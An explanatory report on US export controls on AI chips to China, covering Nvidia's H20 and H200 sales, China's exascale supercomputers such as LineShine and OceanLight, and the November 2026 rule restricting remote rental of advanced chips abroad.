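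US export rules do not stop a Chinese company from making the LX2 in China with its own technology. But an American company would need a licence to sell China an identical chip, and so would a foreign factory that made one with American tools.

Chipmakers have repeatedly designed products to fit just under the limits. The October 2022 chip rule applied only to chips with both a high total processing performance (TPP) and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's low-precision speed but a slower connection. IFP notes that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

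The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The change makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. At its performance density of about 2.9, it would have needed a licence if its TPP had been 2,400 or higher. The Cray sold to India had also been reduced in performance, by using fewer processors of the same technology. Governments agreed on that reduction, while Nvidia decided on the H20's itself.

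### When a CPU becomes an AI chip

BIS probably did not intend the chip limits to cover CPUs. CSET points out that the rule lists several types of processor but not general-purpose ones, which BIS included in a separate anti-terrorism control. CPUs have since gained units for multiplying matrices, because moving data to a separate accelerator takes time and programming effort. These units raise a CPU's TPP even if most of its customers never use them for AI.

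CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products. It found that Tesla's D1 chip and three Tachyum CPUs might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs might need an expedited one. The number is small, but CSET expects it to grow as CPUs improve. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, though only part of that came from data-centre CPUs.

An exporter can use a CPU's base clock rate or its higher boost rate in the calculation, and the choice could put the same chip on different sides of a limit. When CSET wrote, BIS had given no guidance on which rate to use. CSET used the highest rate at which all cores can run, where the maker published it.

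One of the checks on chip factories also works poorly for CPUs. BIS tells factories to look for designs that combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to most AI chips. Few CPUs have such memory, so factories relying on this warning sign would miss most of them. CSET recommends a separate warning sign for CPUs if BIS decides to keep controlling them.

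Exempting CPUs would give China more chips for running AI models and free some of its accelerators for training. Controlling CPUs would encourage Chinese buyers to switch to domestic ones, and American companies could probably restore sales by disabling the matrix units. A CPU without matrix units would still be useful for most simulation, so TPP is a poor tool for restricting weapons simulations, whatever its merits for AI.

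### The H20 and the supercomputer rule

The H20 is slow at training but good at inference, which means running finished models. The chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to generate each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers about 4 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. This difference roughly matches IFP's claim that the H20 is 20% faster at inference.

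Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't include memory speed, so Nvidia's H20 chip was below the chip limits, and Nvidia sold about a million. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that these sales probably broke the separate rule on supercomputers.

The order easily met two of the legal conditions, since the H20 is far above the low speed at which the end-use rule begins to apply and the buyers were Chinese. The dispute was over whether the chips would go into a supercomputer. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach 200 petaflop/s, based on the chip's TF32 speed of 74 trillion operations per second. To stay legal, the three companies would have had to divide the order among at least 494 separate clusters.

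Large AI companies have strong reasons not to split their chips into separate clusters, since connected chips can train bigger models and share work more efficiently. If only ordinary FP32 counts, each cluster could have about 4,550 chips, but the companies would still need around 290 clusters. The size of the order is therefore good evidence that some of the chips would end up in a supercomputer, even on the reading most favourable to Nvidia.

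IFP's evidence of an earlier breach is weaker. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, which IFP estimates would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months. DeepSeek trained its similar-sized V3 model in less than two months, so IFP infers that Tencent probably used a larger cluster. But Tencent has not disclosed how long training took. Its published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, although IFP also cites an independent analysis suggesting that Tencent used H20s for the main run.

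IFP asked BIS to use its power to inform Nvidia that the H20 sales needed a licence. Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had done so. IFP overstates the case when it describes this as official confirmation that H20 exports violate the supercomputer rule. BIS can demand a licence whenever it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a chip will go into a supercomputer, so its demand does not prove that any customer had built one.

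The halt lasted three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume shipments. The administration had decided to allow sales it had stopped in April, although neither the definition of a supercomputer nor the number of H20s needed to build one had changed. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

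As a lasting solution, IFP had also proposed adding memory bandwidth to the chip limits or restricting any data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory. Either change would have covered the H20 directly, without BIS having to predict how a customer would arrange its racks.

### Chip sales to China in 2026

On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls below both limits. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which gives it nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and it has more memory than the H100. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000.

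Tang and Tran (2026) describe the conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. An exporter must certify that its sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US users. It must identify the final users and prevent unauthorised resale or remote use. Chips made in Taiwan must also pass through a US testing laboratory on their way to China, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

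The volume limit is relatively easy to check because the exporter has records of its own shipments, but the conditions on users are much harder to enforce. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can move chips after delivery, hide behind shell companies or share computing power with the military, and that US inspectors have little access inside China. Officials faced much the same problems with the computers of the 1990s, except that a buyer can now carry comparable computing power in a single server.

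BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If most of the chips are as fast as an H200, they would be enough for hundreds of supercomputers under the 2022 definition. A licence can permit what the end-use rule otherwise forbids, so the approvals do not contradict the rule, but they allow computing power on a scale that it was meant to prevent.

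The committee's report highlights four Chinese buyers, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block a chip sale.

Approved chips are also not necessarily delivered, and the committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approved number. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that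 the halt raises doubts about the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing.

An American licence does not guarantee a sale, because China's government also influences how many chips enter the country. Tang and Tran cite reports that the government approves imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also purchases a minimum share of Chinese chips. It has warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

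Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls on countries through which chips might reach China. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia is an obvious target because its recorded server exports to China don't match China's recorded imports. The rule also restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

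BIS presumes that certain advanced chips need a licence unless the factory or packaging company shows otherwise, and the new rule also makes this harder by leaving fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a restricted country. At the same time, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licence requirements that it had never enforced. The Commerce Department plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or further limiting the chips their countries can buy.

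## How did China reach exascale despite the controls?

China reached exascale by designing its own processors and connecting very large numbers of them. Its Sunway OceanLight machine probably passed the threshold in 2021, before Frontier became the first exascale system on the TOP500 in May 2022. A second machine, Tianhe-3, probably passed it too. China submitted neither to the TOP500, so the Associated Press (2026) counts only LineShine and the four American and German machines as publicly verified exascale computers.

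### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The best evidence for OceanLight's speed comes from a simulation of a quantum computer. Google said in 2019 that its Sycamore quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take Summit 10,000 years. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) describes how OceanLight could do a comparable task in 304 seconds. In the largest run, 107,520 Chinese SW26010P processors sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32, or 4.4 exaflop/s in a mixture of FP32 and FP16. The work won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize.

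The FP32 result is a fairly good guide to FP64 speed, because this processor has almost the same peak in both formats. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the processor's FP64 peak as 13.8 trillion operations per second, which makes about 1.49 exaflop/s for 107,520 processors. OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, reached 74% of its peak on HPL. At the same efficiency, OceanLight would score about 1.1 exaflop/s. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, puts OceanLight's HPL speed at 1.22 exaflop/s (misprinted as petaflops) and mentions a rumour that the machine was running by March 2021.

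Tianhe-3's speed is less certain. The National University of Defense Technology, which also built Tianhe-2, based it on the MT-3000, a chip with 16 ordinary cores and 1,536 accelerator cores. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ageing steel in nuclear reactors, gives the machine more than 110,000 nodes, each with a peak of 11.5 trillion operations per second, and a total peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. But 110,000 such nodes would have a peak of only 1.27 exaflop/s, and reaching 1.6 would take about 139,000. Morgan gives a peak of about 2.05 exaflop/s and an HPL speed of perhaps 1.57.

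*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) reports that a small prototype reached 80% of its peak on HPL. At that efficiency, Tianhe-3 would be just above the exascale threshold, based on the lowest estimate of its peak. Han and colleagues used at most 8,192 of its nodes, so they did not test its full speed.

The Sugon 8000 is a third candidate. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026) identifies its accelerators as BW1000s from Hygon, one of the Sugon-linked chip companies that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes unnamed accelerators that can each perform 32.7 trillion FP64 operations per second. If these are BW1000s, the Sugon 8000 would have to reach 68%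 of its peak on HPL to pass the threshold. Frontier reaches 66% and JUPITER 82%, so the Sugon 8000 could fall on either side.

| Machine | Main processor | Number | FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | Best evidence of sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | SW26010P | 107,520 | 1.49 | 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32, in a quantum simulation |
| Tianhe-3 | MT-3000 | over 110,000 | 1.3 to 2.05 | Morgan's HPL estimate of 1.57 exaflop/s |
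| Sugon 8000 | Hygon BW1000 | 45,056 | 1.47 | 1.05 exaflop/s in FP32, in AI training |
| LineShine | LX2 | 45,360 | 2.74 | 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL |

### Why China kept its fastest machines off the list

Sources disagree on when China stopped submitting. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the change to about 2021, while Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) says China had submitted no HPL result since 2019. The second claim is probably too broad, because ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* describes LineShine as the first Chinese submission in quite some time that did not come from Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, so the gap was mainly in large state-backed machines.

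The usual explanation for why China stopped submitting its large systems to the TOP500 comes from Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list. According to Tom's Hardware, he has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. This account is second-hand, but it fits the timing, since the large submissions stopped while Washington was adding China's supercomputer builders to the Entity List.

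China did not hide the machines completely. Chinese teams published processor counts and speeds in papers that competed for an American prize, and Morgan believes that China let enough information leak for US experts to publicize the machines. China may have wanted to avoid the publicity of first place while still letting its scientists publish. Staying off the list also made it easier to conceal suppliers, some of which may have relied on foreign factories or equipment that the United States could cut off.

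### How LineShine works

Dongarra says development of LineShine's hardware began in 2023. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits a team led by Lu Yutong, a professor there. By August 2025, researchers had run a flame simulation on a pilot system with 256 nodes. In April 2026, Huang Xiaohui, deputy director of the Shenzhen centre, said the full machine had been running since the end of 2025, according to *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (Ling, 2026). If so, the LX2 was probably already in volume production when the pilot results appeared.

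The LX2 gets its speed from many slow cores. Each processor has 304 Arm cores, split between two pieces of silicon, and they run at only 1.55 GHz, which saves a lot of power. Morgan thinks the chip very likely also has spare cores, so the maker can switch off faulty ones instead of throwing the chip away. Both features would help a factory that cannot use the newest manufacturing processes.

Each core does most of its arithmetic in a matrix unit. One instruction takes eight FP64 numbers from each of two matrices, multiplies every number in the first group by every number in the second, and adds the 64 products to running totals, for a total of 128 operations on 16 new numbers. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles, puts this instruction at about four times the speed of the core's ordinary vector arithmetic. A program that cannot use the matrix units can therefore reach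 only about a quarter of the machine's peak speed.

Much of the software effort has gone into rewriting other calculations as matrix multiplication. In a climate or fluid model, for example, programmers can group many of the cell updates into small matrix products. Dongarra reports that such calculations then run up to 4.1 times as fast as when a compiler automatically adapts the code for the vector units. The matrix units can reach more than 40% of their capacity, which is good for this kind of work but well below LineShine's 80% on HPL.

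Fast memory is the largest improvement over OceanLight. OceanLight's processor can perform about 45 FP64 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, compared with 15 for the LX2, so the LX2 spends less time waiting for data. Each LX2 has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package and 256 GB of slower memory outside it. A separate copying engine can fetch the next block of data while the cores work on the current one. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* reports that this engine moves data up to 1.4 times as fast as the cores can.

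The network, called LingQi, is also a Chinese design. *CerebroSim* describes eight network connections per node, which are built into the processor packages and can read both kinds of memory directly. The switches form four layers, and only one layer needs optical links, so the network needs fewer expensive optical parts.

The savings limit some programs. If half the nodes sent data to the other half at full speed, they would produce about 18 petabits per second, but Dongarra gives only a lower bound of 3.5 petabits per second for the capacity between the halves. Simulations in which nodes exchange data mainly with their neighbours would lose little speed, while those that reshuffle data across the whole machine could slow down considerably.

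LineShine is compact for its speed. Each cabinet holds 256 nodes, and Dongarra lists a footprint of 333 square metres, compared with 557 for El Capitan. LineShine also uses fewer than half as many processors as OceanLight or Tianhe-3.

### Why use no GPUs?

Tom's Hardware attributes China's CPU-only machines largely to US restrictions on GPUs. Those restrictions explain why LineShine has no Nvidia or AMD accelerators, but not why it has no Chinese ones. The Sugon 8000 shows that Chinese companies can supply accelerators by the tens of thousands. But for simulation, the LX2 CPU was probably the better Chinese chip, because it performs almost twice as many FP64 operations per second as the BW1000 accelerator.

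Chinese designers also had experience with this approach, since OceanLight has no separate accelerators either. Dongarra called LineShine the first CPU-only computer to reach exascale (Ling 2026, *China’s LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*), but that is true only if OceanLight does not count. The label also makes LineShine sound more unusual than it is. Morgan compares the LX2 to a combined CPU and GPU without the graphics parts, and El Capitan's chips work in roughly the same way.

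The design sacrifices some energy efficiency. TOP500 lists LineShine at 52.07 billion FP64 operations per second per watt, against 60.94 for El Capitan. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would draw about 36 megawatts on HPL instead of 42. The extra six megawatts would cost about $4 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour, which is small for a project of this size. LineShine is still about twice as efficient as Aurora, so the lack of American chips did not leave it far behind in efficiency.

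The disadvantage is much larger in low-precision speed, which matters most for AI training. If both machines draw about as much power on HPL-MxP as on HPL, El Capitan does three times as much low-precision work per watt.

### Who made the processors?

China has disclosed the LX2's speed, core count and memory in detail, but not who manufactured it. Dongarra writes that the exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". The supplier of the high-bandwidth memory is also undisclosed.

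Many articles call the chip a Huawei product. Much of this coverage repeats Jon Peddie Research, which attributed the chip to Huawei without giving evidence. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei, presumably through HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, but names no source. Tom's Hardware reports that the project's pilot phase ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, which shows a business relationship but is weak evidence of who designed a later chip.

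The software is better evidence because researchers list it in their papers. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a particle physics paper, reports using the BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI on LineShine, and the team that trained the materials model used a mathematics library called KML. All three are Huawei products for its own Arm servers. Some of this software can run on other companies' Arm chips, so its use does not prove that Huawei designed the LX2. Phytium, which supplied Arm processors for Tianhe-3, is another possible designer. Still, Huawei very probably took part in the project and is the most likely partner in designing the chip.

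Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, probably makes the LX2, using a 7-nanometre-class process. This is inferred by elimination, since TSMC is not allowed to make such chips for China, and China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for newer processes. However, the ban does not rule out TSMC, because Huawei has already obtained TSMC chips through shell companies. SMIC is still the best guess, but nobody has published an analysis of an actual LX2 that would settle the question.

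LineShine has about 1.45 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as much as 18,000 H100s with 80 GB each. The memory comes in about 363,000 stacks of 4 GB, each with a quarter of the capacity of an H100's stacks. They could come from a Chinese manufacturer or from foreign stock that China bought before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. If they are foreign, China might find it hard to build many more such machines.

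Huang claims "full-stack independence" for LineShine, from the hardware to the core software. The claim is more believable if it refers to design and assembly, but it is too strong if it means that no foreign technology was involved. The processor uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company, and any Chinese factory able to make it almost certainly relies on imported equipment.

### Why sources disagree about its size

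Published node counts for LineShine range from 20,480 to about 23,500. Papers from spring 2026 give 20,480 nodes as the full machine, while later ones give 22,680. At 608 cores per node, 22,680 nodes have 13,789,440 cores, exactly the number on the TOP500 list for the HPL run. Lu has spoken of 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets, which would hold 23,552 nodes, or 47,104 processors, if full.

These counts probably describe different portions of one machine. The lowest count equals exactly 80 cabinets, and the HPL run would have used about 96% of the largest. Operators often leave faulty, slow or spare nodes out of a record run. Peak speeds for the "full machine" can therefore differ by about 15% between papers, although this does not affect the measured HPL score.

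Accounts of the network differ too. Morgan is fairly sure LingQi is a variation of InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, but considers Ethernet possible. The particle physics paper reports that its messages travelled over RoCE, a method for sending InfiniBand-style traffic over Ethernet. This makes an Ethernet-based design more likely.

### What the machine proves

LineShine proves that China can obtain more than 45,000 capable processors of its own design and make them work together. The HPL run used all of them on one problem for hours. Reaching 80% of peak also requires a good network and mature software, which are harder to buy or copy than a chip design. The scientific runs described earlier show that the machine can do more than run HPL.

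Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), an official commentary, calls US sanctions a "catalyst for innovation". The sanctions probably increased demand for Chinese processors, but China's domestic effort began before most of the controls. TaihuLight, which led the ranking in 2016, already used Chinese processors. China might also have built a faster or cheaper machine with American chips. LineShine is proof that the controls failed to keep China from exascale, but not evidence of whether they delayed it.

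LineShine provides little evidence that China can make the millions of chips that large AI data centres need. Its processors together contain about 91,000 compute dies. If each die is as large as a factory can normally print, about 60 fit on a standard wafer. The whole machine would then need only about 4,500 wafers, even if two-thirds of the dies failed, and a large chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. A government can also accept a failure rate that would ruin a commercial chipmaker, and the cost of LineShine is not public.

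Colossus 2 has about 100 times LineShine's capacity for AI training. Matching it would take about 4.5 million LX2 processors and more than four gigawatts of power. China would not build an AI data centre this way, because it has chips better suited to the work, such as Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Sites like Horinger are much better evidence than LineShine of how many AI chips China can make.

### Why China submitted LineShine

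Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit the result, but not by the performance. Tom's Hardware offers two reasons for the change. A machine built from Chinese parts leaves Washington fewer supplies to cut off, and LineShine was reportedly developed without public money, which would make disclosure less politically risky. The second reason is hard to accept without more evidence, since the machine belongs to a national supercomputing centre.

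Chinese processors don't fully explain why China submitted LineShine to the ranking. OceanLight had them too, and in 2021 it would probably have led by a wider margin than LineShine does now. By 2026, publicity could do China less damage, because the United States had already added the Shenzhen centre to its Entity List in 2021 and restricted chips for all Chinese supercomputers in 2022. First place also gave China independent confirmation that its technology worked, after Huang had announced in April that LineShine was faster than El Capitan.

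China is still generally secretive about its supercomputers. It conceals who made the LX2, and three of its systems, OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and the Sugon 8000, remain off the TOP500 list.

The state-owned company China Telecom did name the chip suppliers for CTyun HPC, a smaller cloud system that joined the list in November 2026. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), it combines Hygon processors with C588 accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese chip designer, and is the first new system with Hygon chips since November 2018. China Telecom sells computing time to other organisations, so it has a commercial reason to advertise what its machine can do.

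## Who may use these machines without owning them?

Companies can rent AI chips over the internet, and researchers can win free time on many public supercomputers. Until November 2026, US export controls did little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips it could not legally buy. A new rule requires a licence for large rentals outside the United States, but it does not cover data centres inside the country. Access to public machines depends on scientific merit, employer and, for secret work, citizenship.

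### How Chinese companies rented restricted chips

Export law developed to control the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A customer who sends a program to a data centre in Malaysia and gets the results back receives none of the hardware. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power in this way, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to put the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

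CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) warned that such rentals could become common if export controls widened the gap between the chips available in China and those available elsewhere. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes several large ones. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have five- to seven-year contracts.

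Pressure to restrict remote access to chips grew in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and using others remotely through Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, although renting was legal and the department had shelved its draft restrictions.

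In November, a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, made inaction harder to defend. US officials suspect the company of also diverting chips to China. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

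The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, which is very unusual for a BIS rule. BIS issued the rule without inviting comments first, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

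The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what almost everyone else calls AI. An executive order directed agencies to replace the term "AI". "Super Intelligence" here does not mean machines that outperform humans, and an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip such as the H100.

BIS's rule controls the export of chips rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will give Chinese customers a "significant volume" of computing power. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

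A customer counts as "Chinese" here if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba qualifies. The same rule applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Suppliers also have to look for indirect access, such as a local reseller passing on computing power.

### A threshold of about 760 H100s

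BIS rates individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), and a volume of computing power is significant if the combined TPP of all the chips involved exceeds 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $13 million a year to rent.

The table compares the threshold with three clusters described by Tan or in earlier sections. It assumes that INF Tech's Blackwell chips were B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each.

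| Cluster | Chips | Combined TPP (millions) | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | about 760 H100s | 12 | 1 |
| Used to train DeepSeek's V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 | 2.7 |
| Rented by INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 | 7 |
| Rented by Tencent through a Japanese company | 15,000 B200s | 540 | 45 |

At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take them about 60 years. The threshold is therefore much lower than it needs to be to stop frontier training, and it also covers many clusters that companies use to adapt finished models or run them for customers. Most start-ups and university groups rent far less than the threshold.

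Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one system. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

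A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data at every step. It would work much better for inference, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The threshold is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

### Exemptions and deadlines

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, do not count towards the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them a smaller threat to national security. They are also a large part of the business of companies such as ByteDance, so a complete ban would have affected many rentals unrelated to frontier AI.

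The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can train a recommender one week and a language model the next. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means. An operator could ask for a written promise, but without some monitoring it could hardly tell whether the customer kept it.

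Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want to buy more American chips, but weaker for those that already have enough. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable.

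The rule's separate licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries exempts American companies if exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore still build in Malaysia without a licence, but the exemption does not let it serve large Chinese customers there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

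### The gap on American soil

Sending chips from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so the rule does not apply even if a Chinese company rents every chip in the building. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that access, and the Center expects it to rent the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026.

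Those chips would equal roughly 140,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, one of the largest in China. If they make up most of a 13% share of China's remote access worldwide, that access totals at least a million H100-equivalents. Both figures are very rough, because the centre's estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. ByteDance owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, and some of the chips may serve TikTok instead of training language models.

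Chinese companies have had a reason to rent data centres outside the United States, since US intelligence agencies have more legal and practical power to collect information inside the country. But now that those rentals need a licence, American data centres may look more attractive. Tan predicted this in May and argued for closing both routes at once.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to apply export controls to remote access, wherever the chips are, and to impose civil and criminal penalties on cloud companies that break the rules. The act would not by itself ban any rentals, because BIS would first have to write regulations.

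The House of Representatives passed one version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a revised bill in 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed this bill too. It has not become law, and it will lapse if the Senate has not passed it when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

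The November rule has made the bill less urgent but not redundant. The bill would cover American data centres and protect BIS against legal challenges. Stanciuc wrote in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts at all, because its powers concern physical goods. The rule avoids part of that problem by regulating the chips' delivery and use, but a court might still find that BIS has exceeded its authority, especially over chips that operators bought before the rule existed.

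A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports could help BIS find suspicious customers, but companies that profit from those customers would have little reason to file them.

### Is the rule worth its costs?

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If a Chinese company may not buy 10,000 chips because of what it could train on them, it makes little sense to let it train the same model on the same chips in another country. BIS lists cyber-espionage and weapons development among the possible uses. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told senators in December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, although he described remote access as an intended part of the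 earlier policy.

A supplier can switch off a rented chip, which Tan describes as a reason to wait. While Chinese companies depend on foreign data centres, Washington can threaten to cut them off, but it can carry out the threat only once. American agencies may also learn something about Chinese AI from customers of American cloud companies, though outsiders cannot judge how much. This benefit is smaller for a locally owned data centre in Malaysia.

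Tan also reports the objection that individual rentals are too small to matter, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips are far fewer than training a new frontier model requires. By the figures used here, a three-month training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 80,000 B200s, or 35 times as many. But INF Tech's cluster has more than twice the computing power DeepSeek used for V3, so it is large enough to train a capable model from scratch, and Tencent's order is much larger.

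Enforcement is a more serious problem. A cluster at the threshold fits into about 24 racks and draws roughly a megawatt, too little to stand out in satellite images. A customer can hide behind shell companies, disguise its location or spread its work over several suppliers. Tan reports that BIS already struggles to enforce controls on physical chips, so data-centre operators will have to do most of the checking. Large cloud companies can afford compliance departments, but smaller operators may turn Chinese customers away or switch to Chinese chips once China has enough to export.

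The rule has already disrupted business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, that Nvidia has told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused related loans. Much of this business may resume if BIS grants licences, so the total is an upper limit on the early losses and does not measure the lasting cost. China could also retaliate. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

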